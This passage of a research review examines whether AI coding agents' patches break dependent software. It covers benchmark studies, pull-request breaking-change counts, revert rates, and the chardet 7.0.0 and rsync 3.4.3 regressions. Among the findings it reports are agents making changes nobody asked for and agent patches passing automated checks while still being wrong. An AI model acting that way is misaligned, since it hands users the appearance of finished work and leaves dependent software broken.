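| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour preserved | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fixed | 49.3% |
| Vulnerability fixed, new one added | 2.3% |
| Vulnerability not fixed, new one added | 2.2% |

A patch that simply fails to fix a vulnerability leaves users exposed, but their programs keep working. The 20.1% in the second row are the patches likely to break programs. Some altered how the software parses expressions, and others rejected valid input along with malicious input. Of the patches that fixed the vulnerability without adding a new one, 44% wrongly changed something else. The true number of behaviour changes may be higher, because the scheme has no category for a patch that leaves the vulnerability open and also breaks a function.

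These rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary patches, because the researchers chose difficult vulnerabilities and deliberately included misleading information in some prompts. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when prompts contained only correct information and fell to 15% when they contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Results also varied considerably between vulnerabilities.

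The sizes of the paper's categories are also uncertain because they depend on automated grading. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, cites the paper's own statement that its automated grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches contained a known off-by-one error (a count wrong by one), and the automated graders caught 24 of them. The examples of changed behaviour still show how a security fix can break software that depends on the patched code.

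Other tests of security patches also found that a patch can pass a check and still be wrong. *PatchBench* (2026) moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and altered the code so that agents couldn't reuse a memorised fix. According to Vaughan's summary, the best agent stopped the known exploit in 97.2% of cases but fully solved only 59.2%. Stopping a known exploit is a narrow test because the exploit tries only one way in. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* compares ten agent set-ups on 63 real crashes. Even with the best set-up, about 20% of patches passed all the automated checks but were still wrong.

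### Is this problem specific to agents?

People also write patches that pass local tests and do harm. According to flyingpenguin, the Linux maintainers' first fix for the vulnerability in the 1Password study contained the same off-by-one error, which they corrected one commit later. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The human breakage rates for Maven, npm and Go come from a time when people wrote nearly all the code.

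Agents may have an advantage, because they can write tests quickly and a project could require many more tests with each change. But more tests don't automatically help. Xu and Wu cite an analysis of six models by Z. Chen and colleagues, in which prompting agents to write more or fewer tests made no detectable difference to their repairs.

The benchmark studies can't show whether agents are worse than human developers, because they treat the developer's patch as correct, which sets the human error rate at zero. If a second developer fixed the same issues independently, PatchDiff might find that their patches also differed from the first developer's in 30% of cases. Wang and colleagues had no second set of human patches, so we can't tell how much of the 29.6% they found is specific to agents.

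*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it examines agents' and developers' fixes for the same issues. In an early version, *Are LLM Patches Secure*, a language model without agent software added nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. But the models are now old, and the study counts security flaws, which often don't break dependent software.

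Researchers could test whether agents' patches break more dependents than developers' patches by giving both groups the same issues, using only developers who hadn't seen the original fixes. They would keep only the patches that passed the full local test suite, then run the same dependents' tests on the old version and on each patched version. A failure would count only if the test had passed on the old version. If agents' patches broke more dependents, the extra breakage would be specific to agents, or at least to the agents tested. If the rates were about equal, the problem would be the local tests, regardless of who wrote the patch.

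The experiment could also help identify causes. If the difference disappeared among patches that made no unrequested changes, those changes would be the likely explanation. If it shrank when someone other than the patch's author wrote the tests, a better explanation would be that authors make the same mistakes in their patches and their tests.

An experiment comparing how often human and agent patches break dependent software would have to be large. If 2.5% of human patches and 5% of agent patches broke a dependent, researchers would need about 900 patches from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

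## Do agents break compatibility more often than people?

Nobody has yet published an experiment that compares how often agents and people break compatibility when given the same tasks. The nearest evidence comes from pull requests that agents and people sent to real projects, where the two groups worked on different tasks. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found breaking changes about half as often in agents' pull requests as in people's. But they counted only changes to interfaces, and a few very large human pull requests probably account for much of the gap.

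### Counting breaking changes in pull requests

The data come from AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan first described in 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that AIDev lists 932,791 of these pull requests. The collection covers Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its creators identified the agents' work from traces such as branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. Most researchers use a smaller portion of AIDev, which contains 33,596 agent pull requests to repositories with more than 100 stars, plus a sample of human pull requests. The agent pull requests in this portion date from December 2024 to July 2025.

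From this portion, Ferdous and colleagues took 7,191 agent and 1,402 human pull requests to Python repositories. They kept only those for five types of task: new features, bug fixes, performance improvements, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and chores (routine upkeep, such as updating build settings). That left 4,798 agent and 1,026 human pull requests.

They then divided each pull request into file patches. A file patch is the change that one commit makes to one file, so a file edited in three commits counts as three patches. After they removed tests, examples and anything that wasn't Python source code, 23,333 agent and 36,991 human file patches remained.

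For each block of changed lines, their tool reconstructs the code before and after the change, parses both versions and compares them. It looks for 17 patterns of removal, modification and addition, such as a deleted function. The patterns come from AexPy, which the researchers couldn't use directly because it compares complete versions of a package. They call each match a potential breaking change.

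The tool found at least one breaking change in 805 of the agents' file patches (3.45%) and 2,733 of the human ones (7.40%). Breaking changes affected 11.3% of agent pull requests and 21.18% of human ones.

| Type of task | Agents' file patches with a potential breaking change | People's file patches with a potential breaking change |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
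| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people at building software but riskier at maintaining it. Performance work doesn't fit this pattern, since they class it as building and the agents' rate for it was over four times the human rate. The paper's abstract describes the overall rates, 3.45% and 7.40%, as rates for code generation, but in the body they cover all five task types.

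All five agents had lower overall rates than people, from 2.62% for Codex to 5.10% for Claude Code.

The researchers also report a "confidence trap", in which agents break interfaces even when they are confident. About 4% of file patches with a confidence score of 8 or 9 out of 10 had breaking changes, as did 3.16% of those with a score of 10. But 99.9% of the pull requests scored between 8 and 10, so the scores could hardly have separated safe changes from risky ones.

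It's also doubtful that the agents produced the scores, because commercial coding agents don't normally rate their pull requests out of ten. A language model assigned AIDev's task labels, and the scores probably record its confidence in each label, such as "bug fix". If so, there is no reason to expect the scores to predict breaking changes.

### Does the gap hold up?

On average, a human pull request in the sample contains 36 file patches and an agent's contains 5. But the median human pull request changed 52 lines, fewer than the median for any of the five agents, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which studied the same portion of AIDev in all programming languages. The high human average therefore almost certainly comes from a minority of very large pull requests.

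The breaking changes are just as concentrated. If the pull-request percentages refer to the filtered samples, all 2,733 human file patches with breaking changes come from about 217 pull requests, an average of roughly 13 each. The average for agents is 1.5.

The task rates are another clue. Apart from features, no type of human task has a rate above 5.32%, so the overall human rate can reach 7.40% only if features account for at least 85% of the human file patches. That share would be strange for a thousand ordinary pull requests, but a few giant feature pull requests could easily produce it. They could also explain why people in this sample broke interfaces more often when adding features than when refactoring, the opposite of what earlier research found.

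If each type of task counts equally, the ranking reverses, with an average rate of 5.2% for agents and 4.7% for people. This doesn't show that agents are worse, because the human rates for the other four types come from at most about 5,500 file patches in total. The paper gives no margins of error, and a few large pull requests could have shifted those rates too. So the finding that agents are riskier at maintenance is no more reliable than the finding that they are safer overall.

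Some of the large human pull requests may contain other people's work. Developers often merge the main branch into their own to keep it up to date, and the merge commit can bring in dozens of files that their colleagues changed. The human commits in the study touched a high average of 16 files each before filtering, and the paper doesn't mention removing merge commits. The method also counts a breaking change that the author undid in a later commit of the same pull request.

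*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much one pull request can affect results from AIDev data. The study measured how soon later commits changed newly merged code. One pull request contained 41.7% of all the lines that Devin had written in the sample. Later commits changed Devin's code at 0.90 times the human rate when the study counted each line once, but at 1.19 times the human rate when it counted each pull request once. Neither estimate is precise enough to show a real difference.

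The rates per pull request are more trustworthy than the rates per file patch because a giant pull request counts only once. By this measure, agents still broke interfaces about half as often as people (11.3% versus 21.18%). But a larger pull request has more chances to break something, so a fair test would compare pull requests of similar size, for the same type of task, in the same repositories. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that agent and human pull requests in AIDev differ most in how they divide the work into commits and how many files they touch, which determine the number of file patches.

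### What the count leaves out

Two of the researchers reviewed 94 of the 3,538 potential breaking changes to check for false alarms. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, which is a good result, but nobody reviewed the 56,786 file patches in which the tool found nothing. If 2% of those contained a breaking change, the tool missed more than 1,100, about a third as many as it found.

Many of the confirmed matches would not break any downstream software. AIDev includes repositories based on their number of stars, so some are applications that no other program imports. The tool can also misclassify a function nested inside another function as public. Some matches may come from changes that were never merged, because the paper doesn't report excluding rejected pull requests. In Kraishan's data, maintainers merged 76% of human pull requests, 83% of Codex's and only 43% of Copilot's.

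A rough comparison with the earlier release data suggests that the count of breaking changes is too high. If each human pull request had an independent 21.18% chance of breaking a public interface, about 91% of releases that combined ten of them would contain a breaking change. The Maven and Go studies found breaking changes in fewer than a third of releases.

The tool also can't detect behavioural changes, such as a date parser that starts rejecting trailing spaces, and agents and people could differ more in these than in interface changes. The researchers didn't run any dependents' code, and they didn't limit the sample to pull requests that had passed local tests. The study therefore can't show how often an agent's change passes its own project's tests and then breaks someone else's project.

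Agents and people also get different work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. Agents may break fewer interfaces because developers rarely ask them to redesign one.

AIDev also misses much of what agents do. Khosravani and Mockus searched commits and configuration files in more than 180 million repositories and found that counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show signs of Claude Code. The agents they found through pull requests, such as Codex and Cursor, mostly built features, while agents that work in a developer's editor or terminal mostly did maintenance. If agents really are riskier at maintenance, the overall rate of 3.45% understates the rate for agents in general.

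According to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), a significant amount of agent activity on GitHub remains undetected, so the human sample may include some agent-written code. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The agents in the study are now well over a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count with newer ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues come closest. They traced which merged Python pull requests had introduced bugs, comparing 2,275 from agents with 2,275 from humans, submitted up to November 2025. Agents introduced bugs at similar or lower rates, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is only mildly encouraging about compatibility, because many bugs don't affect it and many breaking changes are deliberate, so they don't count as bugs.

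Agents in 2025 probably didn't break Python interfaces more often per pull request than people did, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "half as often."

### Rejections, repairs and reverts

Maintainers reject many agent pull requests before they can reach dependent software. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) report that 46.41% of the bug fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in the AIDev dataset were rejected. They read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes to find out why. The pull request had gone inactive in 53 cases, the agent had failed or become unreachable in 23, the build or tests had failed in 21, and the fix was wrong or incomplete in 17.

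Only one of the 306 pull requests was labelled as a breaking change, though there may have been more among the 151 with no clear reason. Reviewers can reject a pull request for breaking dependents only if they notice the problem, and the failing builds and tests in this study belonged to the projects themselves, not their dependents. The low count is weak evidence that such changes are rare.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Ehsani and colleagues found similar reasons when they labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed the build or tests. Larger changes were also less likely to be merged.

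Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code that maintainers had accepted in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. For every line that an agent or a person added, they recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted it. They classified the later commit by purpose, using its message and the types of file it touched, with a language model for unclear cases.

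Overall, later commits changed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate of people's lines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But bug fixes changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate of people's, with a wide plausible range of 1.05 to 2.12 times. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a modest gap in absolute terms.

For the same amount of changed source code, a scanner flagged 1.14 times as many possible security weaknesses in agents' commits as in people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. For the same number of changed lines in dependency files, agents' commits introduced 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities as people's. Dependents inherit the vulnerable packages as transitive dependencies.

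Corrections also increased with agents' share of a repository's code. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. Commits made by people showed the same pattern, so the increase didn't come only from agents fixing their own code.

Xia and Miller then tested whether six traits of a project predict how often later commits change agents' code compared with people's. The only clear predictor was the share of pull requests merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points, the rate of later changes to agents' code relative to people's was about 6% higher. This rate covers all later edits, including new features and tidying, so it doesn't show that unreviewed agent code needs more bug fixes. Together, the six traits explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

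They suggest that weak testing has a similar effect, but their estimate is in the opposite direction. Later commits changed agents' code relatively more often in projects where tests made up more of the changed files, although this result could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to 215 AIDev repositories and got a less clear result. Agents' code needed corrections at 0.68 times the rate of human code when they identified corrections mainly by keywords in commit messages, but at 1.37 times the rate when they used language models instead. Neither difference was statistically significant. After allowing for the models' mistakes, they estimated that about 24% of the commits that changed earlier code were fixing a fault, whether an agent or a person had written the earlier code.

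The keyword result deserves little weight because the keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed almost perfectly with a person on a sample of 100 commits, and their 1.49 is fairly close to the 1.37 from the language models. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) also found higher odds of a follow-up fix within 30 days for agents' pull requests, by a factor of 1.62 across 218 repositories. Agents' code may well need somewhat more repair, but Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' results and the lack of a clear difference in AIDev leave this uncertain.

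Reverts are a more drastic repair because they undo a change completely. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests contained at least one commit that reverted something. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. The study had no human comparison group, so these figures can't show whether people's pull requests contain fewer reverts.

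Oukay and colleagues examined 500 reverting commits and attributed 22.33% to unintended side effects and overengineering, 22.13% to incorrect behaviour, 17.71% to poor code quality and 12.47% to dependency problems. The largest category fits Wang and colleagues' finding that agents tend to make changes nobody asked for.

Kraishan did include human pull requests. For each merged pull request, he looked for reverts in the next 90 days in the file it changed most. He found them after 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, while the other three agents were close to the human rate. The five agents' combined rate was about 7.7%, which is much lower than the human rate only because Codex wrote three-quarters of their pull requests. Kraishan's method can also count reverts of someone else's work on the same file, which may be why his rates are so much higher than 2.66%.

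### Why repairs upstream say little about harm downstream

If reverts were a good sign of compatibility problems, the agents with the most breaking changes should also have the most reverts. They don't.

| Author | File patches with a potential breaking change (Ferdous and colleagues) | Pull requests followed by a revert (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.62% | 6.1% |
| Copilot | 3.04% | 12.5% |
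| Devin | 4.09% | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 4.20% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 5.10% | 10.5% |
| People | 7.40% | 11.5% |

Codex has the lowest rate in both columns, but the two rankings otherwise have little in common. Six groups are too few to show how closely the two rates are related, and the first column covers only Python. Still, there are good reasons to expect a weak connection.

Many faults add to the repair rate without affecting anyone downstream. Some are fixed before they reach a release. In Rahman and colleagues' sample, when Devin changed its own earlier code, it typically did so within three days of merging, and many projects wouldn't have published a release in that time. Other faults are in parts of a project that dependents don't use, such as its website or build scripts.

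Xia and Miller's method can also miss changes that break downstream software. Lodash's maintainers had no reason to correct the change to `_.sample` that broke the coffee-poll plugin, and any repair would have been made in the plugin's repository, so the method would have recorded lodash's new lines as healthy. It misses a break in the same way whenever dependents deal with it themselves by changing their code or staying on the old version.

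Repairing a fault can also break dependents that have added code to compensate for it. A study of the upstream repository alone would count one fault and one successful repair, and miss the downstream break.

Repair rates also depend on how carefully people look for faults. A project with attentive maintainers may find and fix more faults than a neglected project with worse code. Downstream software would usually be better off depending on the first project, even though its repair rate is higher.

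### Rate and volume

Even a reliable comparison of rates wouldn't show whether agents make dependents' lives harder, because dependents are affected by the number of breaking changes:

breaking changes = number of changes × share that are breaking

Even if a smaller share of agents' changes are breaking, agents can cause more breaks than people by making more changes. For example, if people make 100 changes to a package each year and 10% are breaking, dependents face 10 breaking changes. If agents take over and make 300 changes a year, of which 5% are breaking, dependents face 15.

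This example assumes that agents replace people. If the agents' 300 changes were added to the original 100, there would be 25 breaking changes. If agents made only the original 100 changes, there would be 5. So the effect on downstream software depends partly on whether projects use agents to do the same work with less effort or to do more work.

GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. To keep the number of agent-written breaking changes constant, agents would have had to cut their rate of breaking changes per pull request by about 83%.

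People may still be responsible for most breaking changes. If Ferdous and colleagues' rates per pull request applied across GitHub, agents making 40% of pull requests would account for about a quarter of those with a potential breaking change. They would overtake people when they made about 65% of all pull requests. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from popular Python projects and 2025 agents, and many of the 110 million pull requests went to repositories that no other project depends on.

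Higher volume can also make individual releases look safer while the total number of breaking changes grows. In the earlier example, each release had ten pull requests, each with a 2.5% chance of a breaking change, so about 22% of releases contained at least one. Suppose agents now produce 30 pull requests in the same period, each with a 1.25% chance. If the maintainers put them all in one release, the chance that it contains a breaking change rises to 31%. If they publish three releases of ten pull requests each, the chance per release falls to 12%. Measured by breakage per release, the package would then look almost twice as safe, even though its dependents would face 1.5 times as many breaking changes as before.

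## What happened when AI-assisted releases broke other software?

Repair and revert counts cover only the repository where a change was made. Learning what happened downstream requires following a release to the people who installed it, and two releases from 2026 left enough public records to do that. Dan Blanchard rewrote the Python package chardet with Claude and released it as version 7.0.0. Andrew Tridgell published rsync 3.4.3, a security update to a file-copying program, and most of its commits listed Claude as a co-author. Both releases broke working programs, and neither project's tests had caught the problems.

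### chardet 7.0.0

chardet guesses the encoding of a piece of text, meaning the scheme that turns its bytes into characters. A program that handles files from unknown sources passes some bytes to chardet's `detect()` function, gets back a name such as `UTF-8`, and uses that name to decode the file. People and automated systems download the package more than 130 million times a month.

Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0 on 2 March 2026. In the *Changelog*, he describes it as a ground-up rewrite and a "drop-in replacement for chardet 5.x/6.x". Claude Code wrote it, while Blanchard directed the design, reviewed all the output and took responsibility for the result.

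Version 7.0.0 identified the encoding correctly for 96.8% of 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points more than version 6.0.0, and ran 41 times as fast. This accuracy score doesn't measure compatibility, however. The net gain was about 50 files, so the rewrite could have corrected 50 files and made no new errors, or corrected 150 and misidentified 100 that version 6.0.0 had got right. In the second case, a dependent program whose files were among those 100 would get the new errors and none of the improvement.

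Over the next five months, users and contributors found a series of problems:

| Problem | Type of break | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Text with Git hashes identified as UTF-7 | Behavioural | 7.0.1 (4 March) |
| Text with `++` or `+word` identified as UTF-7 | Behavioural | 7.1.0 (11 March) |
| Encodings returned under new names | Behavioural | 7.1.0 (11 March), with eight more names in 7.5.0 (5 August) |
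| Import path `chardet.universaldetector` missing | Syntactic | 7.1.0 (11 March) |
| Invisible character left at the start of some decoded text | Behavioural | 7.4.1 (7 April) |
| Crash on about 2% of all two-byte inputs | Behavioural | 7.4.2 (12 April) |

The missing import path is the only syntactic break in the table. Python stops with an error as soon as a program tries to import a module that doesn't exist, so developers would have noticed it at once.

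The UTF-7 errors are harder to notice. UTF-7 is an old encoding that represents unusual characters as a plus sign followed by a run of letters and digits. A Git hash, the 40-character code that identifies a commit, also consists of letters and digits, which is probably why chardet misidentified one as UTF-7. A program that relies on that result then decodes ordinary English text into nonsense. In a case that Blanchard fixed only in August, the characters `+LAY` in a plain table would have become a letter from Glagolitic, a medieval Slavic alphabet.

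The new names broke only some dependent programs. Python's decoder accepts several spellings of an encoding's name, so a program that passes the name directly to the decoder keeps working. A program that compares the name with a fixed list or stores it in a database may break. In 7.1.0, Blanchard restored the old names for most encodings but missed some. For instance, `detect()` returned `cp1250` instead of `Windows-1250`. Those errors lasted almost five months.

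The invisible character is a byte-order mark, which some files start with to show the order of their bytes. Python removes the mark when a program decodes such a file as `utf-16` but keeps it when the program uses the more specific `utf-16-le`, which is the name chardet returned. A spreadsheet program that looked for a first column called `id` would then have failed to find it, because the column's name began with the invisible character.

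chardet's developers had solved this problem before. In version 3.0.0, from 2017, they stopped naming the byte order for files with a mark, and they gave compatibility with Python's decoder as the reason. The later rewrite very probably lost this rule.

The existing tests didn't reveal the loss. They ran every line of chardet's code by 7.1.0, and accuracy had reached 99.3% by 7.4.0, but the bug remained in both releases. In 7.4.2, Blanchard added tests that check whether Python can correctly decode text in all 86 encodings in the package's registry. He writes in the changelog that this suite "would have caught the 7.4.1 BOM bug before release". The earlier tests mostly checked whether chardet gave the right label, while the new ones also use the label to decode the text, as dependent software does.

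Semantic versioning allows breaking changes in a major release, and Blanchard listed four. A project that accepted only versions below 7 would have avoided all of these problems. But the promise of a drop-in replacement was a stronger assurance of compatibility than the version number implied, and his list omitted the new encoding names. The errors in the 7.1.0 repair also came in a minor release, which maintainers of dependent projects have more reason to trust.

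Claude wrote the code, but it's unclear whether a person would have done better. Blanchard wanted to avoid the old code's licence, so he told Claude not to consult that code. A human programmer under the same restriction could easily have left out the same rules. Claude's larger contribution may have been to make the rewrite happen at all, since it took five days instead of the months of spare time Blanchard would have expected to need on his own.

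### rsync 3.4.3

rsync copies files between folders or computers and transfers only what has changed, so many people use it for backups. Its dependents are mostly scripts and programs that run the `rsync` command. No package registry lists them, and few of them specify a version. They use whatever version their Linux distribution installs.

Tridgell released version 3.4.3 on 20 May 2026 to fix six vulnerabilities, as he announced in *rsync 3.4.3 released* (2026). Two of them involved symlinks, which point from one location on a disk to another. If an rsync server ran without a common form of isolation, an attacker with write access to a shared folder could replace part of a path with a symlink after rsync had checked the path but before it opened the file. rsync might then read or overwrite a file elsewhere. To prevent this, version 3.4.3 sent many more file operations through a function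 that refuses paths leading outside a permitted folder.

The function also rejected some legitimate paths. A common backup setup keeps each day's copy in its own folder. With the option `--link-dest=../01`, rsync compares today's files with yesterday's copy in folder `01` and stores only those that have changed. The two dots tell rsync to go up one level before it enters `01`. On the affected servers, version 3.4.3 rejected that step even though the folder was inside the permitted area. rsync then transferred every file again, as if there were no earlier backup, and silently filled people's disks.

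Tridgell released rsync 3.4.4 on 8 June, and its release notes list fixes for a dozen numbered issues. In one, a server that shared its whole disk couldn't send any files. Several others prevented people from compiling rsync on older systems. Some of these faults predated 3.4.3.

On rsync's website, Tridgell gives two reasons for the trouble. The test suite didn't cover enough of what users do, and a security release can't have a wide public trial beforehand, because that would reveal the vulnerabilities to attackers. He had added nine tests for the security fixes in 3.4.3. Such tests can show that an attack now fails, but keeping backup scripts working also requires testing rsync's ordinary uses.

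An earlier rsync security update, version 3.4.0, had also caused regressions. Tridgell released it on 14 January 2025, and it was his first rsync release since 2002, according to his announcement. He had to publish 3.4.1 the next day to fix regressions, including a fault in the option that preserves hard links (extra names for the same stored file). Another regression from 3.4.0 made some transfers fail when they passed through legitimate symlinks, and it lasted until 3.4.3, 16 months later. It came from the same function that 3.4.3 then applied more widely.

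Red Hat's *RSYNC package update breaks usage of relative paths in --files-from option* describes an earlier case. After a fix for a 2022 vulnerability, rsync stopped copying files that users had listed with paths beginning with two dots. Security fixes had therefore broken legitimate paths in rsync at least twice before Claude appeared in its commit history.

### How the fixes reached users

When a vulnerability appears in a program, most Linux distributions copy the security fix into the version they already ship instead of moving to a new version. This is called backporting. Debian (2026) prepared a backport for rsync 3.4.1 on 18 May, two days before Tridgell's public release. The backport changed 42 files and added 6,347 lines, including tests.

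Backporting can spread a regression to people who believe they are running old, stable software. Ubuntu's notice *USN-8349-3*, headed "rsync regression", lists corrected packages for four releases. The oldest, Ubuntu 14.04, has an rsync based on version 3.1.0 from 2013. Someone who checked only the main version number would have had little reason to suspect a change from 2026.

The fixes had to reach users the same way. In *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes* (2026), Tridgell apologised for the regressions and supplied patches for versions 3.2.7 and 3.4.1. AlmaLinux included its fix for servers that share a whole disk as patch 63 in a series of 81. Fedora (2026) instead updated to version 3.4.4 after volunteers tested it and one reported that their backup scripts worked.

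The fix is incomplete on OpenBSD, NetBSD, Solaris and older versions of Linux. Affected servers there still reject a relative path to an earlier backup, because those systems lack the feature rsync needs to follow the path safely.

For the next major update, Tridgell tried to remove both causes he had named. He greatly expanded the test suite and set up a private list of people willing to test security releases in advance. Version 3.5.0 came out on 12 August with fixes for 33 vulnerabilities, as he announced in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs* (2026). Each fix had a test that failed on the old code.

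The release still broke some features, and Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026) describes the repairs that followed about five weeks later. Users could again copy from paths that went through symlinked folders, and rsync could again read a saved batch of changes directly from another program. The extra tests and testers may have prevented many other regressions, but nobody can count them.

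### Did Claude cause the rsync regressions?

On 30 May, someone opened an issue in rsync's repository that criticised the project's use of Claude. It soon had more than 300 comments, including threats against Tridgell. The critics' main evidence was the commit history. According to *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), 28 of the 34 commits in version 3.4.3 named Claude as a co-author, up from 9 of 50 in version 3.4.2.

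That evidence is weaker than it looks, because when 82% of a release's commits carry Claude's name, most of its bugs will probably trace back to those commits even if they are no more likely to contain bugs than the others. Claude's name on a commit also doesn't show which lines Claude wrote.

One disputed commit made rsync fill every new block of memory with zeros. GodelNumbering, a commenter on Hacker News, called this a typical language model mistake because zeroing large blocks takes a lot of extra work. Tridgell replied that the idea and the change were his own, prompted by a security report, and that he named Claude in the commit only because he had used it to tidy up a series of commits. The change, which first appeared in 3.4.2, didn't cause the backup failures, and he withdrew it in 3.4.4.

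Those failures fairly clearly came from the fixes for the two symlink vulnerabilities, as seanedwards (2026) found in *Fix --link-dest=../sibling regression from symlink-race hardening (#915)*. But the records don't show whether Claude or Tridgell wrote the faulty part of those fixes. seanedwards used Claude Code to write the proposed repair, which passed all 86 tests that ran.

Tridgell gave his side in a post called "rsync and outrage". Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* reports that he said he had designed a new test suite and reviewed every part himself, while Claude did the "grunt work" and Codex and Gemini served as a cross-check. He admitted that 3.4.3 had broken some valid but uncommon uses, and said he had prioritized security.

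This account leaves unclear how much Claude contributed to the security fixes. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, which defends Tridgell, reports that he used Claude for those fixes too. So Claude may well have helped write the code that broke the backups, but nobody has shown that Claude made the mistake.

A developer can answer part of this question by bisecting the history, which means testing the commit halfway between a working version and a broken one, and repeating the process until only the first bad commit remains. With 34 commits, that takes about five or six tests. Tridgell could then say which lines of that commit he wrote, but that would not show whether he would have made the same mistake without Claude.

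### Comparing rsync's releases

*Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* compares the number of reported bugs per commit in the two rsync releases that named Claude with the number in 35 earlier releases. The two Claude releases averaged 3.78 bugs per 10 commits, while the earlier ones averaged 7.59. Of all 595 pairs of earlier releases, 46% had a bug rate at least as high as the Claude pair's. The author concludes that the Claude releases were ordinary and that the data point towards "not harmful".

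The main objection, which several people raised in logicprog's Hacker News thread *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?*, is that two releases are too few. In the published figures, one earlier release, 3.4.1, had 113 bugs per 10 commits, so every pair of releases that includes it has a very high average. These 34 pairs make up more than 5% of all pairs, so to rank among the worst 5%, the two Claude releases would have needed an average of about 57 bugs per 10 commits, more than seven times the historical average. The test could therefore have detected only a very large increase in bugs.

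The figure for 3.4.1 is itself misleading. The author assigned most bugs to whichever release was the latest when someone reported them.

| Release | Bugs | Commits | Commits naming Claude | Bugs per 10 commits | Days as the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.0 | 6 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3.4.1 | 102 | 9 | 0 | 113.33 | 468 |
| 3.4.2 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 0.80 | 22 |
| 3.4.3 | 23 | 34 | 28 | 6.76 | 19 |

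Version 3.4.1 was a small fix that remained the latest release for 15 months, so its bug count includes bugs that had entered the code in 3.4.0 or long before. Together, 3.4.0 and 3.4.1 had 108 bugs in 69 commits, or about 16 per 10 commits, which is still more than twice the rate for 3.4.3.

Counting bugs per day gives a different result. People reported about one bug every five days against 3.4.1 and 3.4.2, but more than one a day against 3.4.3. This comparison is unfair in the other direction, because people find many bugs in the first weeks after a release, and the public argument sent extra users looking for them. 3.4.0 had the highest rate, with six bugs in its single day.

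Neither measure accounts for severity, so a spelling mistake in the manual counts as much as a failed backup. logicprog, who wrote the analysis, later had a language model rate the severity of about 2,000 reports and found that weighting by severity made no material difference. The comparison still includes only two Claude releases.

The analysis shows that 3.4.3 was not uniquely bad by rsync's standards. It can't show that Claude was harmless, and two releases are too few for critics to show that Claude did harm.

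### Pressure from security reports

Many of Tridgell's defenders offered another explanation, that AI had contributed to the regressions by finding vulnerabilities, whether or not it also wrote bad code. People used AI tools to search old software for security flaws and sent maintainers far more reports than before, which led to more fixes and therefore more regressions.

Tridgell supports much of this account. He says he received a flood of reports, many of them AI-generated. He writes in the 3.5.0 release notes that the volume of security issues would have been "quite overwhelming" without help from others. rsync's releases fixed six catalogued vulnerabilities in January 2025, six in May 2026 and 33 in August 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-source file sync tool rsync 3.5.2 fixes a CPU exhaustion flaw*, reports another security fix in November.

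Other projects have also had more security issues to fix. Regular updates to the Go programming language fixed 14 in 2024, 25 in 2025 and 37 between January and early June 2026. In October 2025, Go's maintainers fixed ten issues in one update and had to publish another the following week because one fix had introduced a new problem.

A flood of security reports can cause regressions. Maintainers have less time to consider each fix and must often work in secret, so fewer people can test it. Any mistake then spreads quickly, because users tend to install security fixes right away.

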